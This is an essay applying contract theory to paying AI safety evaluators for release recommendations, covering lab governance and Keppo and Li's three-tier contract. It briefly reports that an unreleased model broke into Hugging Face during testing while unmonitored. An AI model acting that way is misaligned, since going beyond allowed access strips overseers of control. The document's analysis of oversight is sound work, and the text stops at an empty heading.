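# Paying AI Safety Evaluators for Release Recommendations: Does the Three-Tier Contract Still Work When Withheld Systems Are Not Observed?

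## Who advises a lab on releasing an AI system, and why is paying for that advice hard?

Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), usually called "labs", test each new system before releasing it to the public. Testers look for abilities that could do severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and for signs that the model evades human supervision. Much of this work is done by the lab's own staff, who then advise its leaders on whether to release the system. How a lab should pay for this advice is a problem in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies pay when one side knows things the other does not.

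An evaluator at an AI lab may have to judge whether a new model would help someone with a basic science degree make a known pathogen. A week is enough to run the standard question sets and record the scores. With a month, the evaluator could also reword the questions, give the model search tools, let it try each task many times, and have a biologist work with it. Either way, the lab's leaders receive a memo that ends in "release" or "do not release", and a good writer can make a week's work look like a month's. Misuse may expose a mistaken "release", but if the evaluator wrongly advises against release, a harmless model stays on the lab's servers and the lab may never learn that it gave up a product unnecessarily.

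How hard testers try changes what they find. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets AI laws in California and the European Union, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in its first year under the policy left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In its October 2024 review of that year, the company said it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. An internal report had disclosed the omission, so Anthropic was relying on its staff to report honestly as well as to test thoroughly. In the same review, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months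 to six to avoid rushed work.

### Effort, findings and pay

In contract theory, the principal pays the agent to do work. Here the principal is the lab's leaders, who decide on release, and the agent is the evaluator. The leaders cannot see the evaluator's effort, so they cannot tell a week's work from a month's. They also cannot see the findings directly. If a model gives one alarming answer in two hundred attempts, the evaluator chooses whether to mention it in the memo and how serious to call it. Giving the leaders every log would not fully solve this, because the conclusion rests partly on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research ability took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a similar admission.

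A fixed salary is the same whether the evaluator spends the week or the month on the evaluation. Conscience and professional pride may well lead the evaluator to spend the month anyway, and labs no doubt rely on both, but the salary gives no further reason to do so. The theory is therefore about pay that depends on what happens afterwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new systems are unsafe and that a month of testing gives the correct finding with probability γ, the evaluator's accuracy. Here γ is 0.8, where 0.5 would be a guess. The evaluator values the month's effort at $10,000, and the lab offers a bonus B if the advice turns out to be right. An evaluator who does the work expects 0.8B − $10,000, while one who guesses expects 0.5B. The work is worth doing only if 0.3B is at least $10,000, so the bonus must be at least about $33,333.

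At that bonus, the diligent evaluator earns $26,667 on average for effort that costs $10,000. The extra $16,667 is an information rent, which the evaluator earns because its effort and findings are private. The rent equals what the evaluator could have earned by guessing, and the lab has to pay at least that much on top of the cost of effort. In this example, the rent is c/(2γ − 1), where c is the cost of effort and γ is the accuracy of the tests. It rises steeply as the tests get less accurate, reaching $50,000 at an accuracy of 0.6.

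The lab could avoid paying the rent if it could fine people for wrong advice. Suppose it paid $16,667 for right advice and charged $16,667 for wrong advice. On average, someone who guessed would earn nothing, and someone who did the month's work would earn just enough to cover its cost. Contract theorists usually rule out such fines by assuming limited liability, which means that payments to the agent cannot be negative. The assumption fits a lab because it can withhold an employee's bonus after a bad release but cannot bill the employee for the damage.

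Outcomes also differ in how much evidence they provide about whether a system is safe. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable an outcome is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe, or the reverse. If a serious incident occurs in the first year after 20 percent of unsafe releases and 1 percent of safe ones, an incident has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of "unsafe". The lab will nearly always see a first year without one, which is weak evidence. It follows 99 percent of safe releases and 80 percent of unsafe ones, a ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of "safe".

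All of this arithmetic assumes that the lab eventually finds out whether the advice was right, which it usually doesn't after a "no". If the lab pays the bonus for every "no", an evaluator who ran no tests can write "do not release" and collect $33,333 for certain. If it pays nothing for a "no", an evaluator who has found a danger still does better by recommending release, because there is a one-in-five chance that the finding was mistaken.

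### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, advises on releases. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends the safeguards a model needs before release. The advice is not binding, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group also has more options than yes or no. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it may approve deployment, ask for more evaluation or ask for stronger protections.

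OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced changes to this framework after a security incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

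OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that, under the guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety argument and each should be able to veto the run (*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026). The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews, which nearly ties their careers to the quality of a safety judgement. However, the proposed veto applies to training, which comes before release.

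Accounts differ on who tests OpenAI's systems for catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team that assessed these risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Anthropic organises its decisions around a document called a Risk Report. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the company's subject matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in the company's governance, after the decision. But if the case for going ahead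 relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' systems pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report first.

So the experts' advice is not binding at Anthropic either, although an officer responsible for the safety policy shares in the decision. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, so not every release has its own report.

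Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, Google releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not name that body, but it is presumably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases according to an update on Google's responsible AI work (Google, 2026). Testers supply the forum with evidence for its decisions.

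A tester's finding can still strongly influence a release decision without binding anyone. Under Google's framework, a model that tests place below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk, and its safeguards get no further review. A worrying result leads more people to analyze the model, so the lab has some chance of correcting a false alarm. If an evaluator carelessly reports finding nothing, that test may be the last check before release.

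### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page text. First, companies should run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

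The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and none requires the auditors to finish any work. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to convene the board committee on compliance.

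An auditor with access to the logs could establish whether a lab's staff ran the tests they reported. That would help with the problem of hidden effort, because staff would find it harder to pass off a week's work as a month's. OpenAI has begun something similar. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

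Anthropic has gone furthest in considering what might bias a reviewer's judgement. It requires that an outside reviewer of its Risk Reports hold no financial interest in the company, and it excludes groups whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. These conditions apply only to outsiders. The accord's four layers concern whether controls work. An auditor can confirm that a lab followed its procedure in rejecting a system but still not know whether the system would have done any harm.

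### What the lab sees afterwards

A declined release here means a system, or a version of one, that the lab decides not to release generally. Decisions fall into four cases, depending on what the lab did and what the system was really like.

| Case | Right recommendation | Does the lab normally see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Released and safe | Release | Yes, though only as a continuing absence of serious harm |
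| Released and harmful | Do not release | Yes, if the harm surfaces and someone traces it to the system |
| Declined and safe | Release | No. The lab loses the revenue and users lose the benefit, but nothing reveals the error |
| Declined and harmful | Do not release | No. The harm never happens, so nothing confirms the advice |

When a lab withholds a system on an evaluator's advice, its leaders cannot tell whether the evaluator prevented a catastrophe or blocked a useful product out of laziness or excess caution. In both cases, they see only a model that nobody outside the lab can use.

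Misjudgements about unreleased systems do sometimes come to light. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that no monitoring was running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. That error came to light through an accident, and no lab would want its bonuses to depend on accidents. The labs' routine reviews offer less evidence about withheld models. Anthropic commits to reviewing whether certain past decisions to use a model internally still appear reasonable, but its list of decisions for review has no matching entry for models it chose to withhold.

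A venture capital fund can learn whether it was right to turn down a start-up if the start-up raises money elsewhere and then succeeds or fails. Keppo and Li showed in December 2025 that such a fund can pay its adviser optimally with only three levels of pay, one of them zero, provided that the outcomes of declined deals become known. An AI lab mostly can't learn how a system it withheld would have turned out. Does the three-tier contract still work for the lab, and if not, what else could the lab base the evaluator's pay on?

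## How does the three-tier contract work?

Keppo and Li set their model in venture capital and private equity firms, where a junior professional investigates a company and a partner decides whether to invest or pass. The fund is the principal, and the junior professional is the agent. For a lab, "invest" would become "release" and "pass" would become "do not release". The investment version is easier to follow because every outcome is a sum of money.

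### The model

The fund has one unit of money. If it passes on a company, it keeps the money, so this safe option returns exactly 1. If it invests, the return depends partly on luck and partly on whether the company is in the "low" or "high" state. Low-state companies return less than 1 on average and high-state companies return more than 1, so the fund wants to invest only in the high state. It observes the return but never the state, and the return is imperfect evidence because high-state companies sometimes do badly and low-state companies sometimes do well.

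At the start, the adviser and the fund both know only that the state is high with probability p. An investigation gives the adviser a private finding, "low" or "high", with accuracy γ. The adviser chooses γ, from 0.5 (a guess) to 1 (certainty), at a cost c(γ). A guess is free, and the cost is convex, meaning each equal increase in accuracy costs at least as much as the one before.

The adviser then recommends "invest" or "pass", and may ignore the finding. Once the return is known, the fund pays the adviser S(report, outcome), an amount it fixed in advance for each combination of recommendation and return. The contract is therefore a grid with a row for each recommendation and a column for each possible return. The fund designs the contract by choosing the payment in each cell. Because of limited liability, no payment can be negative.

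Keppo and Li illustrate the model with three possible returns. The two states are equally likely.

| Return | Probability in the low state | Probability in the high state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

A low-state company returns 0.6 on average and a high-state company 1.4. Accuracy γ costs (γ − 0.5)²/15, so certainty (γ = 1) costs 1/60, or about 1.7 percent of the sum at stake.

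### Why the fund has to pay for some passes

If a fund rewards its adviser only for successful investments, the adviser will recommend investing whatever the investigation finds, and so has no reason to investigate. A lab that pays its evaluator nothing for recommending against release has the same problem.

A larger bonus does not help. In the example, suppose the fund pays a bonus of B whenever the adviser recommends investing and the company returns 2. An adviser who knows the state for certain and reports it honestly earns 0.3B on average, because half of the companies are in the high state and three-fifths of those return 2. An adviser who recommends every company without investigating earns 0.4B on average, because low-state companies that return 2 also earn the bonus. Honest work therefore pays less than recommending every company, whatever the size of B, even before counting the cost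 of the work.

Suppose the fund also pays B when the adviser recommended passing and the company returned 0. The well-informed adviser now earns 0.6B, while an adviser who always recommends investing still earns 0.4B, as does one who always recommends passing. Knowing the state is therefore worth 0.2B to the adviser, and the fund can make that as large as it likes by raising B.

### The cheapest contract for a given accuracy

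Keppo and Li split the fund's problem into two steps. The fund first takes a target accuracy γ\* and looks for the cheapest payments that would lead the adviser to choose that accuracy. It then compares targets and picks the most profitable.

Let L(pass) stand for the average payment for recommending a pass on a low-state company, taken over all the returns the company might have. Define L(invest), H(pass) and H(invest) in the same way, with H for the high state. An adviser who works to accuracy γ and reports honestly expects

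T(γ) = (1 − p) × [γ L(pass) + (1 − γ) L(invest)] + p × [γ H(invest) + (1 − γ) H(pass)].

The fund minimises T(γ\*) subject to three constraints, with every payment at zero or above.

The effort constraint fixes how much the adviser gains from a little more accuracy:

(1 − p) × [L(pass) − L(invest)] + p × [H(invest) − H(pass)] = c′(γ\*).

The left side is the extra pay per unit of accuracy, and c′(γ\*) is the extra cost. An adviser keeps investigating while the extra pay exceeds the extra cost, so they stop at γ\*.

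Two more constraints stop the adviser from skipping the work altogether:

T(γ\*) − c(γ\*) ≥ (1 − p) L(pass) + p H(pass)

T(γ\*) − c(γ\*) ≥ (1 − p) L(invest) + p H(invest)

The right-hand sides are what the adviser would earn by always recommending a pass, or always recommending an investment, without investigating. The contract needs no separate constraint for honesty, because an adviser who would rather say "invest" after a bad finding would also say it after a good one, and could have done that without paying for the investigation.

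### Why two payments are enough

The objective and all three constraints are weighted sums of the payments, so this is a linear program. If a linear program has a best solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. The variables here are the payments and the slack in each no-shirking constraint, which is the amount by which working beats shirking. Since there are three constraints, if a best solution exists, there is one in which at most three of these variables are positive.

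The reason is clearest when two constraints hold exactly. If the fund pays in three cells, it has three payments to vary and only two constraints to satisfy, so it can raise some payments and lower others in fixed proportions while both constraints still hold. Adjusting the payments in one direction does not increase the total cost, and the fund can continue until one of the three payments reaches zero.

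Theorem 1 lowers the limit from three payments to two. If the adviser strictly prefers working to at least one kind of shirking, the slack takes one of the three non-zero places and leaves two for payments. Otherwise, the adviser is exactly indifferent between working, always passing and always investing. Both blind strategies would then earn the same amount R, and so would a guess. Since pay rises with accuracy at the constant rate c′(γ\*), working would earn (γ\* − 0.5) × c′(γ\*) more than R. But if each step in accuracy costs more than the last, this extra pay exceeds the total cost of the work, because it pays for every step at the cost of the final one. The adviser would then strictly prefer working, which contradicts the indifference. In the example, certainty would earn an extra 0.5 × 1/15, about 0.033, at a cost of 0.017.

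The indifference is possible only if every step costs the same. Then the program shrinks to two conditions, and two payments are again enough.

So however many returns are possible, the fund can pay in just two cells of the grid and leave the rest at zero. Keppo and Li define a three-tier contract as one that uses at most three values, including zero, in any number of cells, but their proof shows that two paid cells are enough. Any optimal two-payment contract that gets the adviser to work must pay a bonus for "invest" at exactly one return and for "pass" at exactly one return, because a contract that pays nothing for one recommendation leaves the adviser better off always giving the other.

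### When the bonuses go to extreme outcomes

Theorem 2 identifies the two cells, which Theorem 1 does not, but it requires two further conditions. The environment must be symmetric, meaning that the states are equally likely and their probabilities mirror each other, as in the table above. It must also have the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that a higher return is never weaker evidence that the state was high.

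Symmetry allows the fund to treat the two recommendations alike, and both no-shirking constraints then hold automatically. Only the effort constraint is left, so the fund needs the cell that buys the most effort per expected dollar. For a bonus on "pass", Keppo and Li measure this by

(probability in the low state − probability in the high state) / (γ\* × probability in the low state + (1 − γ\*) × probability in the high state).

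The numerator is the incentive that a dollar in the cell creates, and the denominator is how often the fund expects to pay it. This measure depends on the return only through its likelihood ratio, so the best cell has the most lopsided ratio. With γ\* at 1, a dollar of expected pay at a return of 0 creates 0.4/0.6, or about 67 cents, of incentive. A dollar at a return of 1 creates none, because that return is equally likely in both states.

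Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, the most lopsided returns are the highest and lowest ones. This leads to the threshold contract, in which the fund pays a single bonus if the recommendation is "invest" and the return is very high, or if the recommendation is "pass" and the return is very low. A lab would pay the bonus if the evaluator recommended a release that turned out very well, or advised against one that would have turned out very badly.

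The property matters. Keppo and Li give a counterexample with five possible returns:

| Return | Low state | High state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Here total failure and extreme success are due entirely to luck, and only moderate results are informative. The optimal contract pays for "pass" at a return of 1/2 and for "invest" at 3/2, and nothing at the extremes. A fund that used thresholds would pay for "pass" at every return of 1/2 or less and for "invest" at every return of 3/2 or more, so it would also reward luck. It would spend a third more to reach perfect accuracy. The optimal contract still has only two paid cells, as Theorem 1 requires, but the fund has to know which outcomes are informative and can't assume they are the extreme ones.

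Even where thresholds are right, they can produce very large bonuses that are rarely paid. Suppose the lowest return had a probability of 1 percent in the low state and 0.1 percent in the high state, with these probabilities reversed for the highest return. To create the same incentive as in the three-return example, the bonus would have to be about 7.4 times the sum invested. Its expected cost would be lower, about 0.074 of that sum instead of 0.1, because such an extreme return is strong evidence of the state. Few employers would promise a junior analyst that much, and few analysts would give up a steady bonus for a 1 percent chance of it.

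### The example in full

Keppo and Li compare the best threshold contract for the three-return example with the best linear share, which pays the adviser a fixed fraction of whatever the fund ends up with, including the 1 that the fund keeps after a pass.

With accuracy γ, the fund's expected return before pay is 0.8 + 0.4γ. An adviser paid a share α of that return gains 0.4α from each unit of accuracy. The marginal cost of accuracy is (2/15) × (γ − 0.5), so the adviser chooses γ = 0.5 + 3α, where the marginal gain and cost are equal. The fund's return after pay is (1 − α) × (1 + 1.2α), which is highest at α = 1/12. The adviser then chooses an accuracy of 0.75, and the fund earns 1.1, pays the adviser about 0.092 and keeps about 1.008.

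With a threshold bonus r, the fund pays the adviser r if the adviser says "invest" and the return is 2, or says "pass" and the return is 0. The adviser's expected payment is r × (0.2 + 0.4γ), so each unit of accuracy γ adds 0.4r. At r = 1/6, this equals the marginal cost of accuracy at γ = 1, and the adviser investigates until certain. The fund earns 1.2, pays the adviser 0.1 on average and keeps 1.1.

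The table compares these two contracts with two benchmarks calculated from the same numbers: paying nothing, and raising the linear share until the adviser is certain.

| Contract | Accuracy | Return before pay | Expected pay | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Linear share of 1/12 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.092 | 1.008 |
| Linear share of 1/6 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
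| Threshold bonus of 1/6 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Keppo and Li describe the threshold contract's advantage over the linear share as roughly 9 percent. That figure compares the fund's total money, including the one unit it started with. Compared with having no adviser, the linear share adds 0.008 units and the threshold contract adds 0.1, twelve times as much.

The linear share does badly because most of the payment doesn't reward work. An adviser with a share of 1/12 who only guessed would still collect 0.083, which is 91 percent of what the diligent adviser earns. Under the threshold contract, a guesser collects 0.067, or two-thirds of the diligent adviser's pay. The threshold contract still gives the diligent adviser a large information rent, paying 0.1 for work that cost 0.017. The linear share also has a practical advantage, since the fund can pay it without learning what became of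 the companies it passed on.

Keppo and Li also prove, in Proposition 1, that the best contract never brings the fund more than twice the net return of the best linear contract. The proof uses a linear share of zero. If the average company is worth buying, the fund can invest in everything, pay nobody, and earn more than 1, and perfect information could add at most 1. If the average company is not worth buying, the fund can keep its 1, and perfect information could bring the total to at most 2. The bound therefore limits what any adviser could be worth in this model, but it does not establish that a linear share motivates anyone.

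### Bonuses in investment firms

Keppo and Li argue that a few transparent tiers are easy to explain and enforce, and they compare their contract to the tiered bonuses in investment firms, which it resembles only loosely. Under ordinary tiered bonuses, a good result earns a bonus and an excellent result earns a larger one. In the contract from Theorem 1, the two positive amounts belong to different recommendations, and each is paid for only one return. If the bonus for recommending an investment were set for companies that grew tenfold, an adviser who recommended a company that tripled in value would get nothing. A firm that pays three different bonuses for successful investments alone is already paying for more combinations of recommendation and return than the two the theorem needs.

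Most firms also don't seem to fix their bonuses in advance. In Heidrick & Struggles' *2025 North America Private Equity Investment Professional Compensation Survey* of 656 investment professionals, three-quarters said their bonuses were discretionary and did not follow a formula. A partner with discretion could reward an analyst years later for a wise pass, but hoping for that reward is a weaker incentive than the written promise the model assumes. The theorem is therefore better read as a calculation of what a firm could do than as an explanation of current practice.

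### Relatives of the contract

Economists and statisticians have long studied the similar problem of paying a forecaster for a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. Liu and Saona (2026) give a compact account of it in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. A payment rule is called proper if forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. One example pays 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability of success and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 75 percent expects to be paid 81.25 for reporting that belief, but only 75 for reporting 50 percent.

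A proper scoring rule gets the forecaster to report a belief honestly, but it may not make forming a good one worth the effort. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the rule that most encourages effort when payments are capped is V-shaped. The forecaster's expected pay is lowest at the belief everyone started with and rises in a straight line on either side. The only part of the report that affects payment is which side of the starting belief it falls on. The report therefore amounts to a yes or no, so the plain recommendation in Keppo and Li's model is less crude than it may look.

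*Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024) studies a forecaster who estimates a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. For most common error distributions, the best contract pays a fixed prize if the estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. Wu's main result concerns a principal who wants the most precise estimate that a fixed budget can buy, whereas Keppo and Li's fund also values unspent money. The revised version of November 2026 covers a principal who values unspent money too, and the fixed prize is still optimal under a slightly different condition on the errors.

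The prize is all-or-nothing in both models because the principal does best to pay where a dollar induces the most effort. Wu caps the payment, so the principal has to spread the prize over a band of small errors, whereas Keppo and Li have no cap, so their fund can put the whole prize on the single most informative return.

### What the result assumes

The proofs rest on several assumptions that an employer would have to check before copying the contract:

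- The fund sees how a company turned out even if it passed on it. Keppo and Li relax this observability condition only in an extension, where the fund sometimes invests at random.
- The return is evidence about the state, and the fund knows how strong that evidence is. Both sides agree on the starting probability and on the chance of each return in each state.
- Bonuses can be as large as necessary, and the adviser trusts the fund to pay them, perhaps years later.
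- The adviser cares only about expected pay and the cost of the work. The adviser owns no part of the fund, takes no professional pride in being right, and does not mind risk. Risk can matter a good deal: in Liu and Saona's example, a sufficiently cautious forecaster would report 50 percent and take the certain 75, because the honest report pays only 43.75 if the project fails.
- The fund wants the highest return after pay, so it wants the truth whichever way it points.
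- A company's return is the same whoever owns it.

### Why funds can see the deals they passed on

When one fund declines a start-up and another invests in it, commercial databases usually contain some record of the start-up's later funding rounds, sale or closure.

The best evidence on how much a fund can learn this way comes from Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*. They obtained the records of a Chicago firm that considered 8,815 young companies between August 2015 and December 2021, scored 366 of them in depth and invested in 114. They then used PitchBook, a database of private investments, to find out what had happened to the companies by March 2024. They found the following for companies in the American Midwest, the firm's target region.

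| What happened later | Not scored | Scored, then declined | Funded by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Unsuccessful | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The middle column matters most for the contract because it covers companies that the firm's staff investigated but the firm turned down. About 85 percent of them received venture capital from some investor. With records like these, a firm could tell whether many of its rejections were good decisions.

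The picture is still partial because PitchBook shows how much money a company raised more reliably than what its investors earned, and the two can differ widely. One company in the Chicago firm's portfolio raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times what the firm had put in. If the firm had declined it, the funding figures would have made that decision look right. Jang and Kaplan could not find some companies, mostly ones the firm had never scored, and assumed that these had raised no venture capital. A fund that made the same assumption when setting bonuses would sometimes reward an adviser for passing on a company that had quietly done well.

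Even a recorded sale does not always mean that a company succeeded. Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) report in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions* that 53 percent of the average firm's exits were mergers or acquisitions, and several investors told them that many of these were disguised failures.

The same survey casts doubt on the assumption that a company would earn the same return under any owner. Of the investors, 87 percent said they gave their companies strategic guidance, 69 percent helped them find customers and 46 percent helped them hire employees. A company that fails under another fund might have succeeded under the one that declined it, or the reverse. This worry is smaller for the Chicago firm, which did not focus on operational help.

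Some firms informally track the companies they pass on. In *The VC Who Passed on Elon Musk* (Marinova, 2017), Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners discusses the firm's "anti-portfolio", a public list of successful companies that it turned down. Deeter, for example, passed on investing in Tesla. A list like this would help a firm withhold bonuses for bad passes, but it leaves out the companies that Bessemer was right to decline, which are the ones the threshold contract pays for.

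All of these records depend on someone else taking the risk. In Chicago Booth's *For Startups, the First $1 Million Is the Easy Part*, Kaplan suggests that a start-up that talks to enough funds has a reasonable chance of finding one that will invest. If one does, a fund that declined can see how the start-up performs with another investor's money.

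## What happens to the contract if declined options are never observed?

A start-up that one fund declines can turn to another, but nobody else can release a model that exists only on a lab's own servers. Suppose, then, that the return on a declined option is never observed. The fund can't distinguish between the cells in the "pass" row of the payment grid, which correspond to different returns, so it has to pay the same amount in all of them. A recommendation to pass can therefore earn only a flat decline fee, whatever happens later, while a recommendation to invest can still earn a bonus that depends on the return.

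The contract survives this change, but it gets more expensive.

### What the flat fee costs

*Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025) does not calculate the cost of a flat fee, so the calculation below is new. It adds a flat fee to the paper's three-return example to find the cheapest contract under which the adviser investigates until certain.

Call the fee f, and let b be the bonus for recommending a company that returns 2. Bonuses at the other returns would waste money, because neither is evidence that the recommendation was right. An adviser who recommends investing expects b/5 from a low-state company and 3b/5 from a high-state one. The extra pay from each unit of accuracy is

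½ × (f − b/5) + ½ × (3b/5 − f) = b/5.

If declined options are never observed, the fee gives the adviser no incentive to be accurate. A more accurate adviser declines more low-state companies and fewer high-state ones, and because the two states are equally likely, the adviser collects the fee as often as before. The bonus b must therefore provide the whole incentive. The marginal cost of accuracy at certainty is 1/15, so b must be 1/3, twice the bonus in the original contract.

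The fee is still necessary, because it stops the adviser from recommending every company. An adviser who did that without investigating would expect ½ × (1/5 + 3/5) × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 0.133. An adviser who investigates until certain expects f/2 from passes and 1/10 from investments, less 1/60 for the effort. Working is at least as good as always saying "invest" if

f/2 + 1/10 − 1/60 ≥ 2/15,

which means that the fee must be at least 1/10.

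Two-thirds of that fee offsets the adviser's incentive to recommend a company they know is in the low state. Doing so is worth 1/15 on average, because the company could still return 2 by luck. The remaining 1/30 covers the investigation, which costs only 1/60. The adviser collects the fee in only half of all cases, so it has to include twice the cost.

With a bonus of 1/3 and a fee of 1/10, the fund pays the adviser 0.15 on average instead of 0.10, and keeps 1.05 instead of 1.10. Without an adviser it would have 1, so its gain from having companies evaluated falls by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. Aiming for less accuracy would not help. At an accuracy of 0.75, for example, the best contract of this kind leaves the fund with about 1.03.

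| Contract | Does the fund need to see declined companies' returns? | Expected pay | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold bonus of 1/6 | Yes | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| Bonus of 1/3 and flat decline fee of 1/10 | No | 0.150 | 1.050 |
| Linear share of 1/12 | No | 0.092 | 1.008 |
| No adviser | No | 0 | 1.000 |

The flat fee adds six times as much to the fund's return as the linear share does.

### Setting the fee

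An adviser who always says "pass" earns the fee f, while one who works earns f/2 + 1/12 after the cost of effort. If the fee exceeds 1/6, the adviser therefore does better by passing on everything. The table shows what happens at various fees if the bonus stays at 1/3 and the fund follows every recommendation.

| Fee | Adviser's gain from working | From always saying "invest" | From always saying "pass" | What the adviser does | What the fund keeps |
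|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0 | Always says "invest" | 0.867 |
| 0.05 | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.05 | Always says "invest" | 0.867 |
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.10 | Works | 1.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.158 | 0.133 | 0.15 | Works | 1.025 |
| 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.20 | Always says "pass" | 0.800 |

At a fee of exactly 0.10, the adviser is indifferent between working and recommending everything. A cautious fund would pay slightly more, both to make working the better choice and because it can only estimate what the work costs the adviser.

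A fee that is too low is easier to notice than one that is too high. If the fee is too low, the fund invests in everything and soon sees too many failures. If it is too high, the fund sees a long run of recommendations not to invest, which it would also see if the companies really were bad. An AI lab that overpaid for "do not release" could likewise believe for a long time that its evaluators were careful and its models dangerous.

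### Why two payments are still enough

The flat fee makes the fund's linear program smaller because it leaves only one payment for "pass". The same three constraints remain, so in some optimal solution at most three of the payments and slacks are still positive.

The argument for going from three payments to two also holds when the fund doesn't see what happened after a pass, because it uses only the average pay for each recommendation in each state.

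Each recommendation still needs its own payment. "Pass" now earns the decline fee, and "invest" earns a bonus at a single return. The contract therefore has three tiers, with payments of 0, 1/10 and 1/3. It is no longer a threshold contract, because the two positive payments differ and the decline fee doesn't depend on an extreme outcome.

How much more the fund pays depends on how much it learns from the companies it does invest in. In a symmetric environment, if the fund wants certainty, the flat fee raises expected pay by

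c′/(λ − 1) + c,

where c is the cost of the work, c′ is its marginal cost at certainty, and λ is the likelihood ratio of the best outcome in favour of the high state. In the example λ is 3, and the extra pay is 1/30 + 1/60, or 0.05. With a ratio of 9 it would be 0.025, and with a ratio of 1.5 it would be 0.15. Even perfectly informative returns would leave an extra cost of c. This matters for AI labs because a period without a serious incident is only weak evidence of safety.

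If the fund had even noisy evidence about a declined company, it could pay more for some passes than for others. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) analyses contracts based on such evidence.

*Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution* (Balmaceda, Caldentey and Cufré, 2025) studies two contracts, one of which uses the same form of pay. Under that contract, the expert decides when to stop investigating and receives a payment if the principal abandons the project, or a payment that depends on the outcome if the project goes ahead. The alternative contract fixes the length of the investigation in advance and pays only for the time. It avoids information rents, and in the paper's numerical examples it does better when the expert could earn a lot elsewhere or learns slowly. But in the paper's model, time spent on due diligence always produces information, and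 a lab cannot count on that.

### Paying for the test result

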